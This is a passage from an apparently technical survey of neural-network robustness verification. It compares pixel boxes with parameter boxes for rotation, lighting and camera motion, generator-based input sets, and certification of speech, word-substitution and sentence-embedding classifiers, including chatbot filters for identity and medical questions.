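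The first objection is hard to dismiss because an attacker who can choose the photograph doesn't need to alter it. The contest's CNN-7 for 2/255 misclassifies 16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker who tries photographs at random needs about six on average to find an error. The network for 8/255 misclassifies 43%, so two or three photographs are usually enough. At 8/255, the training that makes proofs possible has made this attack easier, since De Palma's adversarially trained network misclassifies only 22%. Other attackers have to alter the object itself. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change some pixels completely but can't adjust every pixel by 3%.

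A per-pixel radius is realistic for some attackers. Someone who wants to get a particular picture past an automatic filter without spoiling it for viewers can edit the file and has a reason to keep the changes small. But the attacker could also try cropping the picture or adding a border, and a proof over a pixel box doesn't show that the filter would withstand either change.

Supporters of the box can reply that robustness on it is a necessary condition, because a network that fails under invisible changes will also fail under larger ones. This holds only if the set R of changes that can really occur contains all of the box B. R contains B for an attacker who edits files and can make any small change, but probably not for a camera on a moving car. Most points of the box are patterns that no movement or change of light would produce, so a counterexample in the box may never occur on the road.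 A proof on B would be sufficient for robustness on R if B contained all of R, but the moving edge example shows that it doesn't.

The reply is right that ordinary testing can't replace the box. Melis and colleagues trained a network to imitate an adversarially trained one, using only unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The imitation classified 81.32% of such images correctly, against 78.95% for the original, so nobody could have told from ordinary accuracy that it was far less robust. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it classified 0.52% correctly, against 42.48% for the original.

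Fixed radii also make papers comparable, but only to within a few percentage points. De Palma's method CC-Dist has a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255 in his results. Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they trained it in their setup, where it imitated a different adversarially trained network, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The contest's CNN-7 used an older method, MTL-IBP, which scores 64.41% in the comparison by Melis and colleagues and 66.04% in the contest, which is higher than the newer AD-CERT's score. The time limit was 600 seconds per image in De Palma's experiments and 1,000 in the others. Results at a common radius are enough to show the progress since 2018, but not to rank methods that are one or two points apart.

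Contrary to the third reply, pixel boxes are not the only input sets for which proofs work at scale. The contest itself includes others, such as benchmarks that place the box on the inputs of an image generator. The scale for pixel boxes is also modest. De Palma needed about 12 days on one graphics processor to verify a network on ImageNet photographs scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels, and the certified accuracy was 14%. According to Ladner and colleagues, the vision transformers in the contest have two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. An object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one. For a system that relies on a camera, the pixel box is thus neither the most realistic input set nor always the easiest to verify, and it makes more sense to base the input set on the changes that will occur in the camera's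 images.

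## Boxes over rotation, camera position and other transformation parameters

When a camera tilts by one degree, thousands of pixel values change, but they all depend on a single angle. A specification can put its box on that angle. Let g(θ) be the image after a rotation by θ. The verifier then has to prove that

for every θ between θ₁ and θ₂, N(g(θ)) lies in Y.

The verifier treats g as extra computation before the network. The composed network has one varying input, compared with 3,072 for N alone. Each further parameter, such as a sideways shift, adds one dimension to the box. The parameters are measured in degrees, pixels or metres, so an engineer can base the box's widths on facts such as how far a camera mount can bend.

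### The cruder choice: a pixel box around all the images

The alternative is to find the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over the whole range of θ, and give the verifier the resulting pixel box. This box can include images that no value of θ produces. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.6 and 0.4, and a network checks whether the left one is brighter. A brightness change between −0.15 and 0.15 adds the same amount to both, so the difference is always 0.2 and the network's answer never changes. In the pixel box, the left value runs from 0.45 to 0.75 and the right value from 0.25 to 0.55. The box therefore contains (0.45, 0.55), where the right pixel is brighter, and the verifier returns a counterexample that no brightness change can produce.

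The loss grows with the number of pixels. If c·x is a linear function of the image, the brightness change moves it by at most

0.15·|c₁ + … + cₙ|, whereas the pixel box allows 0.15·(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

When the positive and negative weights balance, the brightness change has no effect at all, but the pixel box still allows the full amount.

Rotation also makes the sides of the pixel box wide. Turning a 32 by 32 image by one degree changes a pixel on a black-and-white edge near the border by about 71/255, about nine times the usual radius of 8/255, but hardly changes a pixel in a clear sky.

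A proof over the pixel box is still valid, because the box contains every image that rotation within the range can produce. It also contains images that no such rotation produces, and splitting the range of angles into small pieces, each with its own pixel box, reduces this excess.

### Bounding a rotated pixel

After a rotation, the centre of a pixel usually lands between the pixels of the original image, so software computes its value from the four nearest ones. The formula contains sines, cosines and products, and bounding each operation separately makes the final bounds looser. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with DeepG, a program that bounds the whole formula at once. For each pixel and each piece of the range of angles, DeepG searches for one straight line below the pixel's value and one above it.

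Their example is a pixel in an MNIST digit that turns by 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians. At five sampled angles φ, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. DeepG finds the line that stays below all five samples and is as close to them as possible on average, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ. The line may still rise above the true value between the samples. To bound this error, DeepG uses a limit L on how fast the gap r between the value and the line can change with the angle. On a stretch of width w, the gap is never smaller than

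r(midpoint) − L·w/2.

DeepG repeatedly splits the worst interval in two until the bound is precise enough. In this example, it finds that the line is too high by at most 0.08. It then adds a tolerance of 0.02 and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is a sound lower bound at every angle.

A pixel box needs one lower bound for all angles, which can't exceed 0.30, the pixel's value at 45 degrees. The line gives a slightly looser lower bound at 45 degrees, 0.26, but a much tighter one at 0 degrees, 0.97. More importantly, the lines for all pixels depend on the same φ, so backward substitution can continue past the pixels to a linear function of φ alone. A pixel box is the special case in which every line is flat, so the bounds don't vary with φ and the connection between pixels is lost.

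The table shows some of the 2019 results as shares of the images that the network classified correctly. Both methods used the same pieces and took about the same computing time.

| Images | Transformation, up to | Pixel intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift of 2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
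| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Scaling 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

The comparison may slightly understate how well pixel boxes can do, because the interval method bounds the transformation one operation at a time and can return a larger box than necessary. But bounding each operation with sloped lines still certified far fewer images than DeepG. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of the images, compared with 0% for intervals and 90% for DeepG.

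Balunović and colleagues also tested whether training against pixel changes makes a network robust to shifts. They tried 100 random shifts of up to 2 pixels on each MNIST image. An ordinary network failed on 52% of the images and an adversarially trained one on 45.5%, so robustness on the pixel box barely carried over. Training on randomly shifted digits reduced the failures to 4%, and DeepG could certify 46.5% of the images. Adding adversarial training raised the certified share to 77%, probably because the gap between the lower and upper lines acts like a small change to each pixel.

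### Changes of colour and lighting

Some transformations need no new bounding method because ReLU units can compute them exactly. A change of contrast and brightness turns a pixel value x into (1 + k)·x + b and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a fixed photograph, the part before clipping is linear in k and b, and two ReLUs do the clipping:

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, similarly expressed changes of hue, saturation and lightness as layers. Their framework, Semantify-NN, puts these layers in front of the classifier, and an ordinary verifier for l-infinity balls then checks the combined network.

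They also measured how much using pixel boxes reduces the change that can be certified. The table gives the largest change they could certify for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, averaged over images. The last row gives the smallest change at which a grid search found an error. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, while saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

| Input set | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
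|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box, equal sides | 0.4° | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Pixel box, separate width for each pixel | 2.8° | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Parameter box | 24° | 0.169 | 0.080 |
| Parameter box, split into pieces | 108° | 0.389 | 0.273 |
| Grid search finds an error | 118° | 0.404 | 0.303 |

Giving each pixel its own width helps, but far less than keeping the single parameter. With splitting, the certified change is within about 10% of the smallest change found to cause an error, so a better verifier could certify only slightly more. These figures measure robustness against one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is a weaker property than robustness against all nine.

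Rotation was much harder for this method, which certified an average of only 0.008 degrees for the same network without splitting. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. If a verifier certifies a set of images with a single set of linear bounds, it also certifies every blend of those images. Blending a handwritten 1 turned 30 degrees to the left with the same 1 turned 30 degrees to the right gives a faint X, which a good network shouldn't classify as a 1. So the verifier has to split a wide range of angles into smaller ranges.

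The verifier worked on half-degree pieces of the rotation range, each divided into 100 smaller ones. To save time, it bounded every unit on each small piece, merged those ranges and then computed one shared set of lines. This raised the certified rotation to 10.65 degrees, while the grid search found errors at 30.81 degrees on average.

Shifts by whole pixels do not need a box, because they produce only finitely many images. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the network on every shifted version, which took about a second per CIFAR-10 image.

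Uneven lighting, known as a bias field, also fits a parameter box well. It multiplies each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image, for instance

x′(u, v) = x(u, v)·(1 + a·u + b·v),

where u and v give the pixel's position on a scale from −1 to 1. With the photograph fixed, this is linear in a and b, so one linear layer represents it exactly. If a can be as large as 0.2 in either direction, a pixel of value 0.8 at the right edge ranges from 0.64 to 0.96. Its neighbour changes by nearly the same factor, but a pixel box would let one rise by 0.16 while the other falls. The 2026 verification contest includes such lighting changes only indirectly. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 bias-field benchmark among the earlier ones that Relusplitter reuses.

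### Results in 2026

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls geometric robustness intrinsically much harder than robustness on lp balls, because the pixels respond so nonlinearly to the parameters. Its method, PWL, replaces DeepG's single lines with bounds made of several straight segments, which require a mixed-integer solver. But a rotation has only one parameter, so a verifier can also gain precision by splitting the range into more pieces, provided each piece takes little compute to verify.

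*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their program, Super-DeepG, computes bounds like DeepG's but avoids DeepG's slow steps. The best line below a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so the program tries every sample as the touching point instead of calling a solver. It also checks the gaps between samples on a fixed grid, which a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

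The table compares the two programs on DeepG's networks. Its percentages are out of the first 100 test images, including those the network misclassifies without any transformation.

| Images and transformation | Standard accuracy | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° in 6° pieces | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48 s | 1.1 s |
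| MNIST, rotation ±30° in 1° pieces | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel in both directions | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° in 1° pieces | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.8 s |

The 86% in the top row is the same result as the 87.8% from 2019, but as a share of all 100 images instead of the 98 that the network classifies correctly. With one-degree pieces, both programs certify all 98. PWL reached 91% with six-degree pieces, at 28 seconds per image, so on this task cutting the range into smaller pieces was more precise and faster than using better bounds on wide pieces. The speed-up over DeepG, up to 526 times, is partly due to hardware, because DeepG can't use a graphics processor and ran on a CPU.

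These rates are high compared with those for pixel balls. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 10 degrees moves an edge near the border by almost three pixels, which puts the image far outside any usual pixel ball, yet the verifier can certify 65 of the 74 correctly classified images at ±10 degrees. The networks are different, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with the 35% to 40% certified at a pixel radius of 8/255, but the number of parameters seems to matter more than the size of the pixel change. Each additional parameter adds a lot of computation, however, because it multiplies the number of pieces.

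Pixel boxes can still be competitive when the pieces are small enough and the network's training suits the boxes. FGV, a fast verifier based on pixel intervals, certified 63.2% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of ±10 degrees, on a network trained for it. It split the rotation range into pieces of 0.0002 degrees, giving 100,000 pixel boxes per image, and took about a second. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in about the same time with 1,600 pieces. On DeepG's network, which had no such training, FGV certified no more than 23%, even with ten million pieces.

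TinyImageNet remains difficult. On a network from the 2024 verification contest that was not trained for rotation, Super-DeepG certified 18 of the first 100 images for rotations of ±5 degrees. FGV certified 10 before it ran out of memory. Cohen and colleagues have so far verified only classifiers and leave runway detection, where the network also has to locate the runway, to future work.

### Moving the camera instead of the picture

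All these formulas rotate a stored picture, which isn't quite the same as rotating a camera. A tilted camera records new parts of the scene at the corners, while a program has to fill them in. Semantify-NN extends the border pixels outward, whereas Cohen and colleagues' formula treats everything outside the picture as black. The two also interpolate between pixels differently, so a certified rotation of 10 degrees covers a different set of images in each. When a camera moves forwards, near objects grow faster in the picture than distant ones, and no rotation or scaling of a flat picture reproduces that.

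The MetaRoom benchmark starts from a three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms. For each camera position, a program projects the scanned points onto an image of 56 by 32 pixels, and a network has to recognise which of 20 kinds of object it shows. The parameter is the distance the camera moves along one axis or the angle it turns around another. In the contest version, though, the specification gives the verifier a pixel box instead of this parameter. The benchmark's proposers computed the box by finding the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the range of camera positions. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a simplification of the one-parameter problem.

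The ranges are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees in each direction. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, a turn of 0.00025 degrees moves the centre of the picture by about 0.0002 pixels and changes a pixel on a sharp black-and-white edge by about a twentieth of one 8-bit level. An ordinary camera would usually store the same pixel values. Images made from the scan may change less smoothly, because each pixel takes the colour of the nearest scanned point, and even a very small movement can change which point that is.

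Either way, these proofs cover much less than a robot's camera moves in normal use. Covering one degree in each direction would take 4,000 such boxes per image, one centimetre in each direction would take 1,000, and all combinations of the two would take 4 million. The benchmark is a useful test of verifiers, but its proofs are little evidence that a robot will recognise a chair while driving past. A parameter box with sloped lines, as in DeepG, could probably cover wider ranges, but someone would first have to bound the projection from the scan.

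Such a pixel box also has to cover the camera positions between those that the program rendered. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a million evenly spaced tests between 0 and 90 degrees still leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees between tests. DeepG's limit L closes these gaps for rotation, and a box made from rendered images needs a similar argument.

### Generators that learn the change from examples

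There may be no formula or scan for fog or wear on a road sign. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) therefore learns g from pairs of original and changed images, using a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). One part of this network compresses the change into a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, and another part, the generator, rebuilds the changed image from the original and z. After training, the input set for a fixed original x consists of the images g(x, z) for all z in a small region.

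The main objection is that a proof covers only what the generator can produce. If it never learned to draw heavy fog, no box over z contains heavy fog, however wide it is. The 2020 paper measures this with the approximation error, the distance from a real changed image x̃ to the closest image that the generator can produce:

error(x̃) = the minimum of ‖g(x, z) − x̃‖ over all z in the region.

A small error means the set comes close to containing the real changes. The paper also measures the expected error when z is drawn at random, to check that realistic changes are likely and not just possible. It proves that training a CVAE achieves both aims, but only if the network has enough capacity, so the errors still have to be measured. The errors also depend on the example pairs, so a low error gives no information about snow if no pair shows it.

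Even a small error means the proof doesn't cover the real image, because that image is still outside the input set. One remedy is to verify N(g(x, z) + e), where every entry of e can vary between −δ and δ for some small δ. The proof then covers every real image whose pixels are all within δ of those in a generated image. The average error per image isn't enough to choose δ, because it can be small even when one pixel is badly wrong. The extra pixel box also brings back thousands of varying inputs, which makes the input set harder to split.

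The dist_shift benchmark uses this approach for a shear, which slants MNIST digits sideways. It comes from *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which trains a separate CVAE for each kind of change on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The generators end in sigmoid units, S-shaped functions that keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so the verifier must also bound the sigmoid with straight lines. The contest network's 792 inputs are the 784 pixels of the digit, which are fixed, and 8 latent variables. Another network chooses the centre of the box by predicting the average change for that digit. If its prediction is poor, the box may miss the typical shears, and a reader can't tell this from the proof.

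Shear is a convenient test because it also has an exact formula. Super-DeepG used that formula to certify all of the first 100 MNIST images for shears of up to 2%, without a generator. An exact formula, where one exists, is usually the better choice because there is no learned approximation to check. The benchmark is still a useful model for changes that have no formula, and comparing the generator with the exact shear can show how much the generator misses.

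The image-based taxiing benchmark, LinearizeNN, combines two physical inputs with two latent variables of an image generator, which range from −0.8 to 0.8. An engineer can set the limits on position and heading from the runway and the aircraft, but the limits on the latent variables have no physical meaning. How much image variety these limits include depends on how the generator was trained. If each latent variable was sampled uniformly from −1 to 1 during training, the box contains 64% of the combinations. With a standard normal distribution, it contains only about 33%. The generator may also fail to reproduce rare conditions, such as a wet taxiway at sunset, for any value of the latent variables.

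The benchmark's property, a comparison with a linear function, is also modest. It can be a step in proving that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but it doesn't prove this by itself.

The objection is strongest for the cGAN benchmark, because the generator and the network that estimates the vehicle's distance were trained together as the two halves of a generative adversarial network. They may share an error. If the generator draws a vehicle at 12 metres when the input specifies 10, and the second network estimates 10 from that picture, the property holds and the verifier proves it. The proof shows that the two networks agree, but checking whether the estimates are correct for real photographs would take photographs with measured distances. The second network also scores how real the picture looks, but the property doesn't use that score, so the proof covers even pictures scored as fake.

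## Text, speech and other sequences

Every point in a box over pixel values is a picture that a screen could show, though many of these pictures are strange. Text is discrete, so the box instead encloses a region of embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language system uses to represent words or sentences. The point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "great" probably corresponds to no word, so nobody can type it.

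A box also sets separate bounds for the input at each fixed position, but people add, drop and reorder words. Speech can shift and stretch in time too, but its individual values behave much more like pixels.

### Speech: a box over audio samples

A digital recording is a list of samples, thousands per second, that trace a sound wave. A loudspeaker can play any such list, so an l-infinity ball around a recording has a clear meaning: someone adds a faint noise of any shape. Ryou and colleagues give its radius in decibels, relative to the largest sample in the recording:

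radius in decibels = 20·log₁₀(largest change / largest sample).

At −70 decibels, each sample can change by about 0.03% of the peak. Going down another 20 decibels divides the change by ten.

Before the recording reaches the network, a program cuts it into short frames, computes the strength of each frequency, adds up the strengths in ten bands and takes logarithms. Most of these steps are linear, so the verifier can follow them exactly. Ryou and colleagues enclose the remaining two, squaring and taking logarithms, between straight lines. The lower line for the square has to stay above zero because the next step takes its logarithm. When they used plain intervals for these two steps instead, the share of spoken digits they could certify fell from 86% to 61% at −90 decibels and from 70% to 20% at −80.

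Their classifiers are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a recording frame by frame and carry a state from each frame to the next. At every step an LSTM multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, for example

σ(x)·tanh(y),

where σ and tanh are S-shaped functions. The verifier needs a plane below this curved surface and another above it. As in DeepG, it fits a plane to sampled points and then shifts it by the largest error, but here a formula gives that error exactly. The program computes five candidate planes for each bound and adjusts a weighted average of them to suit the property.

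Looseness still builds up from frame to frame. In a test on MNIST digits, the network read each image as a sequence of strips. At a radius of 0.01, the verifier certified 91% of the correctly classified images with four strips and 63% with seven.

On recordings of 35 different words, Ryou and colleagues certified 75% of the correctly classified ones against changes of −110 decibels and 46% against changes of −100. A 16-bit audio file stores samples in steps of 1/32,768 of full scale. At −100 decibels, the radius is at most a third of a step, so the box around such a file contains no other 16-bit recording. At −70 decibels, the radius is at most about ten steps.

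Ordinary changes to a recording are far larger. Turning the volume down by 1% changes the loudest sample by 1% of the peak, which is −40 decibels, or about 30 times the radius at −70 decibels. Delaying a pure tone of 1,000 hertz by one sample, at 8,000 samples a second, changes some values by 77% of the peak. A box over audio samples is therefore a reasonable model of faint added noise, but it doesn't cover another speaker or a slower pronunciation.

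### One box per word

Verifying a text model first requires deciding which changes to the text to allow. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word with a similar one. Each word has up to eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that keeps words with opposite meanings far apart. The researchers then use a language model to remove substitutes that make the sentence much less plausible.

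The input set at each position is the bounding box of the embeddings of the word and its substitutes. A sentence of 20 words with eight substitutes each has nine choices per position, so 20 boxes cover 9²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) sentences. Film reviews are longer, and in the IMDB collection that Jia and colleagues used, the median review has 10³¹ variants and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹. No computer can try them all, but interval arithmetic bounds the network's output for all of them in one pass.

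The bounds are useful only if the network is trained for them. With standard training, a convolutional network classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 7.9% after a search for harmful substitutions, and intervals certified just 0.1%. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy under the search to 35.2% and the certified share to 0.3%. Training on the interval bounds raised these figures to 75.0% and 74.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

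As with any bounding box, the excess can be large. Suppose two interchangeable words have the embeddings (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). The coordinates add up to 0.9 for both words, but in their bounding box the sum runs from 0.5 to 1.3. If the network's first layer computes this sum, it is better to compute it for each word first and then take the box. Jia and colleagues therefore train a layer that transforms each word's embedding, and place the box after it. When they placed the box before this layer or left the layer out, they certified at most 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

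*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a tighter set, a simplex, which contains only weighted averages of the allowed inputs. A linear function reaches its maximum and minimum over a simplex at the corners, which here are real texts. The other points in the simplex still match no text. The method covers synonym substitutions in word-level networks and character changes in character-level networks.

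A proof of this kind depends on the list of substitutes. Changing "good" to "best" may leave a review positive, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. Jia and colleagues considered giving all interchangeable words the same embedding, which would avoid the need for a verifier, but found that chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

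### Inserted and deleted words

Adding a single word can take a sentence outside the box. If someone puts "honestly" in front of a 20-word sentence, every original word moves one place to the right. The original first word is then compared with the box for the second word's synonyms, and the last word has no box. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work.

If only a few edits are allowed, a verifier can use a separate list of boxes for each pattern of edits. Deleting one word from a 20-word sentence gives 20 shorter sentences, each with 19 synonym boxes, one per word. With the full sentence, that makes 21 proofs. Allowing up to two deletions takes 211 proofs, and up to three takes 1,351. Insertions work the same way if the inserted word comes from a fixed list, which an extra box covers.

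In a recurrent network, the state after the first few words doesn't depend on the later ones, so a verifier can compute it once for all texts that begin the same way. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a study of proofs for natural language processing (NLP), describes a 2021 method for LSTMs, Abstract Recursive Certification, that stores and reuses these states. A verifier could go further and keep one bounding box of states for each combination of words read and words deleted so far. For up to two deletions from 20 words, that would take at most 63 boxes, though the bounds would be somewhat looser.

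Local robustness would be the wrong requirement for deletions, because removing "not" from "not good" should change the answer. Welbl and colleagues (2020), whose work Casadio and colleagues summarise, instead require that a network never become more confident as words are deleted. They used interval bounds to prove this for networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Current language models split words into smaller pieces, which complicates word substitutions. If "film" is one piece and its synonym is two, the substitution shifts every piece after it. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), interval methods do not apply to models that read characters or pieces of words. That is too strong for characters, since the simplex method covers character substitutions, but it fairly describes the difficulty whenever an edit changes the input's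 length.

### Boxes around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues avoid the problem of length by embedding the whole sentence at once. A sentence encoder, which is a large neural network, turns a sentence of any length into a vector of fixed size. They verify only their classifier, which takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 units, for a total of about 4,200 parameters.

They chose two tasks in which a mistake could have legal or medical consequences. The first is to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Several legislatures have proposed laws that require an honest answer. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 questions and remarks, half of which call for disclosure if unclear cases are included. The second task is to recognise medical questions so that a chatbot can decline to answer them. Its dataset has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical.

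The simplest input set is an l-infinity ball around each sentence's embedding. Casadio and colleagues tried half-widths of 0.005 and 0.05. They also built bounding boxes, some around a sentence and versions of it that had typing errors, changed words or complete rephrasing, and others around all the training sentences of a class.

Such a large box usually also contains sentences from the other class. A shrinking procedure removes these one at a time by moving one side of the box just far enough to exclude each, choosing the side that loses the fewest sentences from the intended class. Clustering also reduces the box size, by dividing the sentences into 50 to 250 groups of neighbours and giving each group its own box.

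All the boxes use rotated embeddings. For the two points (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), the bounding box is a square with an area of 0.16. After a 45-degree rotation, the points differ in only one coordinate, so their box has zero area. For many sentences, the method rotates the embeddings so that the directions in which they vary most line up with the axes. The classifier works on the rotated embeddings, so the verifier still receives an ordinary box.

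Casadio and colleagues judge a set of boxes by two percentages. Verifiability is the share of boxes on which the verifier proves that the classifier always gives the right class. Generalisability is the share of new sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one box. These sentences are further edits of the training sentences, 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones.

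The table gives their results for classifiers without robust training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, and Marabou is a complete one developed from Reluplex. Volumes in 30 dimensions are hard to picture, so the third column gives the side length of a cube with the same volume.

| Boxes | Average volume | Equivalent side | Proved, ERAN | Proved, Marabou | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
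| Robot: one box, shrunk | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.46 | 0% | – | 50.9% |
| Robot: 250 clusters | 6.4 × 10⁻²² | 0.20 | 0.4% | – | – |
| Robot: equal sides, half-width 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot: around word edits | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Robot: equal sides, half-width 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 | 88.7% | – | 2.0% |
| Medical: one box, shrunk | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.52 | 0% | – | 37.1% |
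| Medical: 250 clusters | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.22 | 4.1% | – | – |
| Medical: equal sides, half-width 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical: around rephrasings | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.12 | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Medical: equal sides, half-width 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 | 97.9% | – | 0.1% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but nearly useless. For the medical questions, ERAN verified 97.9% of these boxes, but together they contain only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences, so the verification rate alone would be misleading. The verifier proved nothing about the largest boxes, and even those miss about half of the edited robot questions and more than half of the medical ones, partly because shrinking the boxes excluded some of them.

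The boxes around word edits have almost the same volume as the equal-sided boxes of half-width 0.05, but they do better on both measures. Their sides are wide in the dimensions where rewording moves the embedding and narrow elsewhere. Together they fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the bounding box of the training set, yet they contain almost half of the new sentences. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the new sentences come partly from the same kinds of edits that shaped the boxes.

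Generalisability counts all the boxes, including those the verifier couldn't prove. If the proved boxes hold a proportional share of the new sentences, the proofs for word edits cover about 5.6% of those sentences (11.7% of 47.7%). The same calculation gives 1.7% for the smallest boxes, so the boxes around edits still cover more.

### Training and choice of verifier

Robust training raises this figure. Casadio and colleagues searched each box for points the classifier got wrong and trained on them. For the robot questions, the share of word-edit boxes that Marabou could prove rose from 11.7% to 45.1%, so the proofs would cover about 21% of the new sentences. Test accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.4%. Adding edited sentences to the training data without such a search did little to raise the proved share for the robot questions and reduced it for the medical ones.

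They conclude that training works best on boxes built from edits, but their results only partly support this. On the robot word-edit boxes, a classifier trained on equal-sided boxes reached 41.9%, only three points less than one trained on boxes built from edits. On the medical rephrasings, the difference was larger with Marabou (66.2% against 82.2%), but with ERAN the classifier trained on equal-sided boxes did slightly better.

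The share of boxes proved depended as much on the verifier as on the training. On the medical rephrasings, with the classifier trained on them, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the boxes, Marabou 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%. Elsewhere in the same work, Casadio and colleagues say that Marabou achieves higher verifiability than α,β-CROWN, which these results contradict. A low share of proofs on embeddings may therefore be due largely to an imprecise verifier, as it can be on images.

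### When a sentence lands in the wrong box

For sentences, the embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of embeddings and the meaning of the sentences that map into it. A program can check whether a given sentence's embedding lies in a box, but it can't invert the encoder to list every sentence whose embedding does. A person reviewing the specification therefore can't see the full set of sentences it covers.

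Casadio and colleagues give an example that starts from the message "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A chatbot asked to rephrase it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which has nothing to do with being human. If the new question's embedding lies in the box, the verifier can correctly prove that the classifier treats it as a question about identity, even though that classification is wrong. They call this an embedding error and want papers to report how often it happens, alongside verifiability and generalisability.

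A bounding box can include embeddings of sentences with the wrong meaning, either because the encoder puts unrelated sentences close together or because the program that edits the sentences changes their meaning. Turning "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee" produces a different medical statement, so the medical edits leave out negation. If an edit is faulty, the box includes the embedding of the altered sentence and all the points between it and the original.

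The harm from an embedding error depends on the filter. The error blocks a harmless message if the filter is proved to classify everything in a box as a medical question, but lets a dangerous one through if the filter is proved to classify everything in the box as safe to answer. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter must catch.

They also tried two GPT-based encoders, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The boxes around edits had at least 10⁵² times the volume of those from a small encoder with 22 million parameters, and the verifier proved fewer of them. A half-width of 0.05 is therefore meaningful only if the specification also names the encoder and any rescaling of its output. On the robot questions, training on the boxes from the largest encoder raised the share of relevant questions that the classifier caught from 87.3% to 99.8%. But about 40% of the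 messages it then flagged were not about identity, compared with 3% before. Boxes that large probably contain many unrelated sentences.

### The safeNLP benchmark

The verification contest includes this kind of specification in its safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues still list under its 2024 name. Each of the benchmark's 1,080 specifications requires a small classifier to be locally robust on a box around embeddings.

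The benchmark suits a contest because its networks have few inputs and its boxes have unequal sides that come from actual rewording. But the verifier never processes a sentence. A tool that settles all 1,080 specifications has shown that it can analyse the classifier, but its score doesn't depend on how many new sentences the boxes contain. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it may not correspond to any sentence.

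### Where large language models stand

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify than the small classifier because of a step named attention. It gives every word a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to combine information from all the words. Suppose each of 20 words has a score between −1 and 1. The largest possible share for any one word is

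e¹ / (e¹ + 19·e⁻¹) ≈ 0.28.

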